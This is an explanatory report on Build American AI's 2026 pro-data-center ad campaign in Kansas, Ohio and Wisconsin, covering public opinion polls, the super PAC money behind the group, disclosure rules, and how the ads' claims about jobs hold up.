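# Build American AI's data center ad campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin before the 2026 midterms

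## What was announced, when, and why in these three states

Build American AI is a US nonprofit, launched in 2025, that advocates building AI infrastructure quickly and adopting one national set of AI rules. On 31 August 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Data centers are buildings full of computers, in this case used mainly to train and run AI, and they use large amounts of electricity and often water. The announcement came nine weeks before the midterms, the elections for Congress and most governorships halfway through a president's term.

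The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, must name its donors, and may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Build American AI is instead a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit that may do some political work and need not name its donors publicly.

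Build American AI gave the news first to Axios, which published *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The money would go to paid advertising, grassroots engagement, research, public education and efforts to get unpaid press coverage. The campaign would then expand as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions. On the same day, the group announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to back state and federal candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who do not.

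The size of the campaign is less clear than much of the coverage suggests. Build American AI said it planned to spend "millions", and the first Axios report does not break that down by state or type of spending. The group also told Axios that it had about $50 million in cash, which is a bank balance rather than a budget for the campaign. The summary at the top of *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) describes the whole sum as money for pro-data-center campaigns, and other reports called it a war chest for the same purpose.

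Build American AI wanted the United States to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment, which was milder than a plain demand to build. It offered Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models. Texas was an odd choice because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had spent recent weeks criticizing data centers. He had told companies to pay for their own infrastructure and had paused new grid approvals pending an audit. Build American AI, which had AI investors behind it, still praised his approach to costs as the right balance, which gives some idea of how far opinion had moved by the end of August.

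### From the announcement to the election

- 31 August: Build American AI announces the campaign. President Trump posts a defense of data centers on the same day.
- 3 September: Moore reports on the campaign and describes the spending as still planned.
- 9 September: Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, describes ads aimed at Wisconsin, Kansas and Ohio as the group's most recent "blitz".
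- 2 October: Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reports on the American Infrastructure Alliance, a separate body whose first job is to stop states from blocking data centers.
- October: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that AI money in politics is clearly not working, a remark reported by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
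- 3 November: Election day. By Stan's count, voters reject data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.
- 4 November: Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists the defeated members of Congress with the most pro-AI records. Four of them are from Ohio and Wisconsin.
- 6 November: PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) covers the governors' races. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers have ended long Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.
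- 10 November: Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, put the ballot count at 44 of 47 measures passed, 21 of the 47 in Ohio.

The last count calls for some caution because its publisher, More Perfect Union, is an advocacy outlet on the winning side, and the same article also gives a second count, in which all but one measure passed and eight were still undecided. The direction of the vote is clear from both counts. Texas and Georgia, two of the three states that Build American AI had offered as models, elected governors who had run against the industry.

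The date of the first ad is harder to establish. Ecarma's article is the best evidence that ads for the three states were out by 9 September, but it gives no air date for them and links to none of them. It links instead to ads in Meta's public library of Facebook and Instagram ads. The ads Ecarma quotes promote a national AI plan, and one of them ran in August, so the group was advertising on AI policy before it turned to data centers in the Midwest. On 3 September, Moore described the spending as planned. Together, the two accounts suggest that the ads for the three states began in the first days of September, but this is an inference from the tense each journalist used. A start in "early October", a date that circulates online, is unsupported and hard to reconcile with Ecarma's article. Firmer evidence would have to come from television stations' political files, dated entries for the three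 states in Meta's library, or a commercial ad tracker.

### The opposition the campaign was answering

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in a survey conducted 2–18 March 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). It asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the United States. Forty-eight percent strongly opposed construction, 23% somewhat opposed it, 20% somewhat favored it and 7% strongly favored it. Some later coverage misdates the poll to May.

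Gallup asked a matching question about nuclear power plants in the same survey, and 53% opposed one in their area. It has asked that question for a quarter-century and never recorded more than 63% opposed, so data centers started out with more opposition than nuclear plants have had in any of its polls. Opposition to data centers was highest, at 76%, in the Midwest, which includes all three of the campaign's states.

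The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) best shows how public opinion has changed. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It asked whether they supported or opposed building new data centers in their area. Sixty-one percent were opposed, up from 49% in February and March, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed.

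In roughly the same weeks of early spring, Gallup found 71% opposed to data center construction and the Annenberg survey found 49%. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did so in the summer, while Gallup's four answers included no neutral option. The 12-point rise within one pollster's series is therefore good evidence that opinion changed, but comparing one pollster's spring figure with the other's summer figure provides very little evidence of change.

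A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, conducted over six days in early June, fits the same pattern. According to BOE Report (2026), an energy news site that carried the Reuters story, 57% would oppose a data center in their community and 14% would be fine with one. A third agreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, while 64% disagreed.

By August, published polls put opposition to local data centers at between 46% and 75%. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports the lowest figure, with 46% opposed and 26% in support. Data centers still ranked last among ten kinds of local development, behind housing, highways and solar farms. The highest figure comes from a mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers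 in 2026 poll* (2026) adds that only 4% in that poll would strongly support a local project, down from 13% a year before. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked a question close to Gallup's and found 65% of about 3,200 adults opposed.

Persuading people that AI is good might not persuade them to accept a data center nearby. Annenberg found that opposition to data centers jumped while views of AI barely changed, with 39% expecting AI to be bad for the country, compared with 42% in the spring. Heavy users of AI were more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, but 60% of them still opposed a data center nearby, compared with 64% of non-users.

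The industry's favorite answer to opponents, that companies will pay for their own power, addresses only some of the objections Gallup recorded. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in an April web survey, half named the resources that data centers consume, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth raised economic costs, including higher utility bills, which a promise to protect electricity customers would address. In the March survey, worry about the environment divided opponents from supporters much more sharply than worry about the price and supply of energy did. Jobs were the main reason people gave for favoring a local data center, mentioned by 55% of supporters, so the group at least had one argument that already appealed to them.

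In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, some pro-AI industry groups offered another explanation for the backlash, blaming China and countries in its sphere of influence for a wave of hostile social media posts. Their examples included a Facebook page called "Kansas Life" run from Bangladesh. They conceded that they could not measure how many posts came from China or its proxies, and that foreign accounts were not the only cause. The page's foreign origin is a reason to be suspicious of it, but does little to explain why majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup and Annenberg that they were opposed.

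State governments had already begun to act on public opinion. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers, a temporary ban on approving or building the largest kind.

### What voters were already seeing on the air

When Build American AI began its campaign, opponents of data centers were paying for nearly all the ads on the subject. NPR analyzed records from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, and MPR News published the results in *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, House and Senate. Such mentions were rare in January but rose to 62 in June, more than 110 in July and roughly 164 in August.

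The money was split almost evenly, with over $22 million for Republican candidates and over $21 million for Democrats. NPR found that both parties made largely the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need reining in. Democrats ran nearly twice as many different ads, 127 to 67.

The even split is due in large part to Georgia, which accounted for about 30% of all the spending and more than half of the Republican share. Most of the ads in its governor's race attacked a single Republican candidate, who lost a primary runoff in June. Outside Georgia, Democrats spent at least $18 million and Republicans at most about $11 million, based on NPR's rounded figures. The two parties' spending may therefore not be equal in the states where Build American AI chose to start.

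NPR's figures cover ads in particular races through the end of August, so they describe conditions before the campaign and cannot show what the group spent. AdImpact's own records show that two of the group's three states were already crowded with ads. The two biggest advertisers in AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) were Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Ohio, at $2.4 million, and a group active in the Wisconsin governor's race, at $926,000.

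Republicans had been asking the industry to defend itself. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026), published on 19 August, reported on a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns. The committee called data centers a "sleeper issue" of the election and warned that a Republican defeat in Ohio would make politicians elsewhere wary of them. One Republican operative complained, in Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, that the companies were "just used to fluffy ads" and did not know how to fight. Build American AI announced its campaign twelve days after the memo became public. The timing suggests a connection, but no document shows that the memo prompted the campaign, which may well have taken longer than twelve days to prepare.

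### Trump's post of 31 August

On the day of the announcement, President Trump also argued for data centers, but in a very different tone. "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame," he wrote on Truth Social, his social network. He said the only reason for communities to refuse data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor", and that those who wanted jobs and lower taxes should "let Data Reign".

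The promises in Trump's post were close to Build American AI's own, which also rested on jobs and local tax revenue. But the group was trying to tell worried residents that their concerns were reasonable and that good policy could address them, while Trump, the country's most prominent supporter of data centers, was telling them they had no case. Axios' *Let data reign* reported frustration and confusion among Trump's own followers, and Democrats quickly used the post to portray AI as a billionaires' project forced on ordinary people. Republican candidates had by then spent weeks moving away from the issue. Build American AI had both Republicans and Democrats in its leadership and needed to persuade both, so it had little to gain from a fight over whether people agreed with Trump.

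Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, is a former vice president of a Republican digital firm. In The Daily Signal's *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*, he judged the administration's public relations on data centers sufficient, though Trump had said on 19 August that they "could use a little public relations help". Leamer also praised the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their projects need.

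### Issues, races and the choice of states

Build American AI said that for now it was "focusing on the issues and not specific races", Axios reported on 31 August. The distinction is partly legal. An issue ad argues for a policy or point of view without asking for a vote for or against a candidate, and a 501(c)(4) group can run such ads without becoming a campaign committee. The words "for now" left room for the group to turn to specific races later, which it could do through Building the Future.

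All three states were electing governors, who have more say over data centers than Congress does. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting their construction. The winners in November would also sign or veto the 2027 bills that the group had named as its next concern. The idea of a moratorium had come up in both parties' primaries for governor in Kansas, data centers had become a central issue in a toss-up Senate race in Ohio, and they were an issue throughout the race for governor in Wisconsin. Even an ad that named no candidate would reach people who were already hearing about data centers from the candidates.

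The first Axios report gives no reason from the group for choosing these three states. Moore points to the industry's own interests there. OpenAI was planning a very large data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Amazon, Google and Meta all had projects in Ohio. That explanation fits Ohio and Wisconsin well but Kansas less well, since Moore mentions many planned data centers there but no OpenAI project. All three states had a competitive statewide election in which data centers had become an issue.

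Georgia, Michigan and Pennsylvania would have met that test too. Build American AI may have passed over some of them because others in the industry were already there, though this is a guess. The Data Center Coalition, the largest trade association in the field, has set up local advocacy groups in eight states since 2024, and Moore found that its ads in Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia and North Carolina had drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube. Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin are not among those five.

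## Who paid for the campaign

The public record shows only one donor to the nonprofit Build American AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC, gave it $500,000 in October 2025, which is 1% of the roughly $50 million in cash that the group reported in August 2026. The super PAC must name its own donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so its funding is documented almost to the dollar. Much less is public about the money that went from the super PAC to the nonprofit, and no published figure shows how much the nonprofit then spent on ads in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

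### The donors to Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a stated $100 million. It planned to back friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to both groups.

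Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $25 million from the management company of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz on 22 August, $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, on 12 September, and $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company. Leading the Future's next *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for January to March 2026, lists one contribution, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on 11 February. The contributions total $75.1 million, all but $100,000 of it from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans.

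Leading the Future had announced $50 million from the Brockmans, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and said in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), citing The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, reported that it never came. Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time".

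Lists of the super PAC's backers often include two other investors, Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Conway gave $500,000 to its affiliate Think Big rather than to the super PAC itself. Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, has been on the lists since the launch, but the gifts above add up to the full $75.1 million without him. He may have promised money and not paid it, or given to a part of the network that does not report its donors.

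### Why the published totals differ

The $75.1 million Ecarma reported in September matches the contributions in the two filings. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, lists $75.54 million because it includes about $436,000 in bank interest.

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) reports a much larger figure, $125 million, from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The gap is probably because the filings list the firm's gifts twice. Each $25 million gift appears once under the firm's name and again as $12.5 million each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, marked "partnership attribution". The extra lines identify the people behind the firm's gift and add no money. Leading the Future's own total for 2025, $50.1 million in contributions,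 adds up only if the firm's money is counted once.

Koltai's $125 million total appears to count the same $50 million twice, once as the firm's and once as the founders'. Koltai does not show the sum, so this is an inference, but those two amounts and the Brockmans' $25 million add up to exactly $125 million. Counting the $50 million once gives a better total for these donors, $75 million.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, another tracker, puts the network's total at $80.8 million, including $5.5 million raised by Think Big and $250,000 raised by American Mission. But NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that $5 million of Think Big's $5.5 million in 2025 came from Leading the Future itself, and the other $500,000 from Conway. The tracker therefore probably counts that $5 million twice, and the network's disclosed money from outside donors comes to about $75.9 million.

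Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported in April 2026 that the network said Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, but filings at the time showed a little over half of that. Some of the difference may be money promised but not yet given, since the $100 million at the launch equals $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz plus the $50 million then expected from the Brockmans. If the April figure included the $25 million still missing from the Brockmans' expected total, about $39 million is unexplained. If it did not, about $64 million is. Build American AI is the obvious place for that money to have gone, because it is an affiliated group that files no donor reports with the FEC. The sums fit its stated $50 million in cash, though no document confirms that the money went there.

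### Where the super PAC's money went

Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, according to Koltai's count. Most of it went to two other super PACs: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. FEC filings list the payments up to March, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported those for the second quarter.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
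|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | Build American AI | $500,000 | Leading the Future |
| 15 December 2025 | Think Big and American Mission | $5 million each | Leading the Future |
| 24 February 2026 | Think Big and American Mission | $5 million each | Leading the Future |
| 4 March 2026 | American Mission Florida, a state committee | $3 million | Leading the Future |
| April–June 2026 | Think Big and American Mission | $10 million each | Axios |

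These payments add up to $43.5 million, including $20 million each for Think Big and American Mission. Consultants, lawyers, polling and other running costs took another $0.9 million through the end of March, which leaves roughly $7.6 million of Koltai's total unaccounted for. The super PAC must have paid out nearly all of that after June. It ended June with $31 million, about what it would have had if the $20 million in transfers were its only large payment that quarter. Its reports for July onward would list the recipients.

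Having one super PAC for each party lets the same donors pay for opposite messages. Koltai found two ads that didn't mention AI: a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

Citation Needed counts $18.7 million in independent expenditures by Think Big and $16.3 million by American Mission. An independent expenditure pays for a message that openly supports or opposes a candidate and isn't coordinated with any campaign. The biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI bill and lost a Democratic primary for the House in June. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. None of the eight candidates the network spent the most on was running in Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin.

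Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed FEC records for The Intercept and found that only 5% of direct spending by the super PAC networks of Leading the Future and its main rival had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network. That cash total was less than the $50 million Build American AI had stated two months earlier, at the end of August.

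Even the disclosed spending is hard to trace fully. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge found that the super PAC Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. When the money goes to a new company with no public record, the filing may not reveal who made or placed the ads. The allegation is about the super PAC's spending, and no one has shown that Build American AI paid for its own ads in the same way.

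### The other 99%

The documented transfers include only one payment to Build American AI, $500,000 from Leading the Future, which the filing labels a "donation". One sentence in NOTUS's report on the 2025 filings could mean that the nonprofit received $5 million, as the two super PACs each did, but the filing lists $500,000.

A later transfer from the super PAC is possible, but it could not explain most of Build American AI's $50 million in cash. The super PAC's filing for January to March shows no payment to the nonprofit, and its balance at the end of June rules out a large one in the second quarter. If the whole $7.6 million left over from Koltai's total went to the nonprofit before the end of August, the super PAC would have supplied about $8 million, or 16% of the $50 million. Think Big and American Mission received less than $6 million more than they spent on candidates. Even if they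 gave all of that to the nonprofit, about $36 million would still have come from other sources.

If Build American AI's statement about its cash was true, it must therefore have had large donors of its own. Its early plans suggest the same. When the group launched, a person familiar with the plans told Axios that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*). Based on the cost estimate in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the $500,000 would barely have covered the ads the group bought to recruit supporters.

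The founders of Andreessen Horowitz are plausible donors, since they paid for two-thirds of Leading the Future, and Build American AI is its offshoot. The Brockmans look less likely to have supplied much of the rest. In June, Brockman put the couple's donations at $25 million "so far", and all of it appears in Leading the Future's filing. If he was counting donations to the entire network, the couple had given nothing directly to the nonprofit by then. A technology company, a data center developer or another investor could also have given the money. Transformer reported that it was unknown whether any AI executives or companies had contributed directly.

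It is well documented that AI billionaires funded Leading the Future, which passed $500,000 to Build American AI. That they also supplied the remaining 99% of the money is an inference from the groups' shared origins, leaders and aims. Moore calls the nonprofit "backed by" Andreessen and OpenAI's president, and Citation Needed says the network's committees share the same core backers. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither identifies another payment to Build American AI.

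The last step, from the nonprofit to the ads, is even less well documented. The group promised to spend "millions" across three states and several kinds of activity, but has not published what it spent. Transformer estimated the cost of the earlier recruitment ads from data that Google and Meta publish on political ads. The same data could give a minimum for online spending in the three states, and television stations' records could give one for broadcast ads, but neither would show who funded the group.

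### What the law lets the group keep private

A super PAC must itemize contributions from anyone who gives more than $200 in a year and report its own payments, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit is mostly exempt from both requirements. The nonprofit files a public tax return each year that shows its total income and spending. The return for 2026 would normally not be due until May 2027, and the group can request a six-month extension.

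Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, estimates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms. Dark money groups spend on elections without disclosing where their money came from. The center lists OpenAI among the donors, but OpenAI told its staff that it was not making such donations, and Leading the Future's two filings do not list the company as a donor.

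A nonprofit has to disclose more when its ads come close to a federal election. If it openly urges people to vote for or against a candidate for Congress, it must report the spending as an independent expenditure. A second rule covers some ads that make no such appeal, which the law calls electioneering communications. The rule applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The ad runs on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio.
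- It names a federal candidate, or identifies one in some other clear way.
- It runs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary.
- It can reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district where the candidate is running.

A group that spends more than $10,000 on electioneering communications in a year must notify the FEC within 24 hours. *24 Hour Notice of Disbursements/Obligations for Electioneering Communications* (2024) is an example of the form, filed by Building America's Future, an unrelated group with a similar name. A nonprofit generally has to name only donors who gave at least $1,000 to further those ads, so a donor who makes a general gift can stay anonymous.

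For the 2026 election, the 60-day period began on 4 September, four days after Build American AI announced its campaign. A television ad in Ohio that praised or criticized either Senate candidate after that date could have triggered a notice. An ad arguing that data centers bring jobs, without referring to a candidate, would not have triggered one, regardless of its cost or timing. The rule also excludes online ads and ads about candidates for governor, whose races fall under state law. All three states targeted by the campaign were electing governors.

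Television stations must keep public records of who buys time for messages on national political issues, including the price, the dates and the names of the sponsor's officers. A viewer could learn from these records that Build American AI had paid for an ad, but not who had funded the group.

### Building the Future

Building the Future, a super PAC announced the same day as the campaign, registered with the FEC under committee number C00960328. It reported no money raised or spent by 30 September and began running ads in mid-October, according to Citation Needed.

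Building the Future had made $2.51 million in federal independent expenditures by 1 December, according to Transformer's tracker, all in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. American Mission also backed Graham, bringing the network's total for that race to $5.2 million. South Carolina was not one of the three states where Build American AI had started its campaign. Any spending on candidates for state office, such as Ty Masterson, who ran for governor of Kansas, would appear in state records.

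Building the Future's funder is still unidentified. The trackers show $2.51 million in spending and no contributions because a super PAC must report large independent expenditures within a day or two but can wait until its next regular report to name its donors. Money that arrived after 14 October did not have to appear until a report due on 3 December, a month after the election. Citation Needed says Building the Future has the same backers as the rest of the network, but its own page lists no contributions to the committee. The backers could have given the money directly or through Leading the Future or Build American AI. If it came from Build American AI, the super PAC would have to name the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit's own donors could remain anonymous.

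### The people in charge, and OpenAI's distance from them

Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, came from the Republican firm Targeted Victory and had advised Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Moore found that Leamer is also a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy nonprofit, and owns a consulting firm that earned more than $150,000 from a construction trade group in 2024. That payment came before Build American AI existed and is not evidence that builders funded the campaign, although data centers are a large source of construction work.

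Leamer runs the group with an operative from Democratic circles, according to Ecarma. Leading the Future has a similar pair of leaders. Zac Moffatt is chief executive of Targeted Victory, Leamer's former employer, and Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and is a spokesman for Fairshake. Moffatt and Vlasto explained Build American AI's purpose to Axios when it launched, which suggests that the nonprofit and the super PAC worked closely from the start.

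Brockman has become an awkward donor for the network. In a May interview that Stan cites, he acknowledged disagreeing with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions. He went further in a June message to staff, describing the super PAC as "so much of a distraction for people here". In October, according to a Reuters report that Koltai cites, he was publicly urging safeguards for AI while the group he had funded opposed regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the pressure behind the canceled donation. In July, a group of OpenAI employees said they would put more than $200,000 into a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

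OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June, that the Brockmans' involvement is personal and that the company neither directs Leading the Future nor can see into its operations. It also said that no outside political group speaks for it. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had earlier told CNN that OpenAI was not giving to political action committees or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

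OpenAI's stated policies had also moved away from the network's. In 2025, both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Nine days after Build American AI announced its data center campaign, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state AI bills until Congress acted. Build American AI was still running ads against rules that varied from state to state.

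Given these statements, it is inaccurate to call the campaign OpenAI's. But the company still had an interest in the outcome, since it was planning large data centers in Ohio and Wisconsin. Lehane also had a link to the network's methods, as Transformer reports that he often gets credit for the crypto industry's earlier strategy of pairing super PACs with a nonprofit that recruits supporters.

### Public First Action, by the same standard

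Leading the Future's main opponent also relies on a nonprofit that can keep its donors private. The nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that supports stricter AI safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic member of Congress from Oklahoma, helps lead it. Public First Action funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports both.

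Public First Action's one disclosed donor is Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million early in 2026 and had given a total of $40 million by the time of Koltai's November report. In April, Carson told Axios that the group had more than $50 million in cash. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so at least $30 million came from undisclosed donors. Anthropic's money could make up at most 40% of the group's cash in April, compared with the 1% documented at Build American AI. Anthropic announced its gifts itself, while Build American AI's one known gift became public through the super PAC's filing.

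Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that it not go toward elections. Yet by November, Public First Action had sent about $24.3 million to its three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. If the condition covered all of Anthropic's gifts and the group kept to it, undisclosed donors must have supplied all of that money. A restricted gift can still free other money for elections by paying for policy work.

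Some Anthropic employees gave to the super PACs under their own names. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April to June lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and nearly $2.2 million from five other employees. Together they gave more than 90% of the contributions it received in those three months. Public First gave $3.3 million to other committees in the same period, so voters who saw the resulting ads would have had to trace the money through at least two organizations to find the donors.

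## What the ads said about data centers, and whether it is true

Build American AI argued that data centers bring lasting jobs and local tax revenue, that households need not pay for the centers' power, and that foreign adversaries had helped stir up opposition to them. Data centers do create jobs, but few stay in a town once construction ends. The tax revenue depends on how much of it the state and the town have already given away. Companies can cover the full cost of their own power, and some states now require them to cover part of it, but the national pledge the industry cites is voluntary. The claim about China rests on one disputed report.

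### The ads that can be identified

The ads made for Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin are the least documented part of the campaign. None of the early reports, by Axios, Moore and Ecarma, gives a title, script or speaker for any of them, and no script has turned up elsewhere. The best evidence of their content is the group's social media posts, statements to reporters and announcement, whose arguments the ads probably repeated.

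The group argued much of its case for data centers in posts on X. One said "Data centers are not evil" and called them "job providers, service providers" and the source of the technology that made the post possible. Another accused critics of "betting against America". The posts Ecarma links to addressed a national audience and came before the three-state campaign. They date from 21 May to 13 August 2026, based on their identification numbers, which include the time of posting.

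Of the group's national ads that Ecarma links to, the closest to the subject of data centers was an appeal to sign a letter asking Congress for "investment in grid capacity and chipmaking". *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a statement the group gave Bloomberg when the campaign began. In it, the group warned against letting "the loudest and most extreme voices" decide the country's future and said that driving investment away would mean losing "good-paying jobs". By then most Americans opposed a data center in their own area, so "extreme" poorly described the people the group had to persuade.

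Other sponsors' ads are easier to describe, and voters could easily have mistaken them for Build American AI's. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose state groups were already advertising elsewhere, runs a national campaign called America Connects, which its chief executive, Josh Levi, described to Heatmap as "evolving". Heatmap found ads on streaming television and social media that promoted the economic benefits of data centers and answered complaints about energy and water, with content that was evidently AI-generated. *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (Baumhardt, 2026) shows stills from Ohio, Oregon, Pennsylvania and North Carolina side by side, and the videos were much alike. The Ohio version came from a group called Connected Ohio, and people there who remember a data center ad from the summer of 2026 may well be remembering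 that one.

For comparison, the Coalition's group in North Carolina spent $367,272 on ads, including 747 spots in about a month, 189 of them on Fox News, according to CityView. A campaign costing several million dollars across three states would be much larger.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, made the ad whose script has been reported in the most detail. In Popular Science's description, a narrator who grew up in Altoona, Iowa, recalls that "work started to slow down" and that the town then welcomed a Meta data center. "Now, we're bringing jobs here," the narrator says, over pictures of a diner, a farm and a water tower.

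| Ad or post | Medium and place | Date | Message | Speaker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, three-state ads | Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin; medium unknown | By 9 September 2026 | No script found | Unknown | Ecarma |
| Build American AI, letter to Congress | Facebook and Instagram, national | By 9 September 2026 | A national AI plan, with investment in the grid | Unknown | Ecarma |
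| Build American AI, posts | X, national | May–August 2026 | Data centers bring jobs; China fuels the opposition | The group itself | Ecarma |
| Connected Ohio | Video, Ohio | By 28 July 2026 | Much like the Coalition's videos in other states | Unknown | Baumhardt |
| North Carolina Connects | Television, audio and billboards | About one month | Economic benefits; answers on energy and water | Unknown | CityView |
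| Meta, Altoona | Television, national | Ran for months | A data center brought jobs when other work slowed | Narrator, as a local parent | Popular Science |

In late October, O'Shea Becker (2026) reported in *National political action committees pour money into Kansas data center politics* that political committees friendly to data centers were also sending money and messages into Kansas. So a pro-industry ad there in the last week of the election was not necessarily part of Build American AI's issue campaign.

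### Jobs

Build American AI wrote of the people who build data centers, "Their jobs are not temporary." Ecarma compares this claim with research from the Brookings Institution and others, and concludes that most of the jobs a data center creates directly are temporary construction work. Even a large facility typically needs fewer than 200 permanent staff, including technicians, guards and maintenance workers, because a data center is mostly equipment that needs little attention.

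The group's claim can fairly be read as being about workers who move between projects. An electrician who finishes one data center may start on another the next month and have steady work as long as the boom lasts. Gavin Baker, an investor whose defense of data centers spread widely on the day of the announcement, made this argument. Axios summarizes his case that construction is raising demand for electricians, plumbers, welders and heating and cooling technicians, and notes that the building-trade unions have become some of the industry's most important allies.

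A construction worker's career may outlast the project, but a county deciding on a rezoning request needs to know how many jobs will remain there after the builders leave. The Altoona ad has the same problem because its narrator talks about jobs "for our next generation" in the town itself. A town that hopes to replace a lost factory would need many more permanent jobs than one data center usually provides, though several data centers on one campus would add up.

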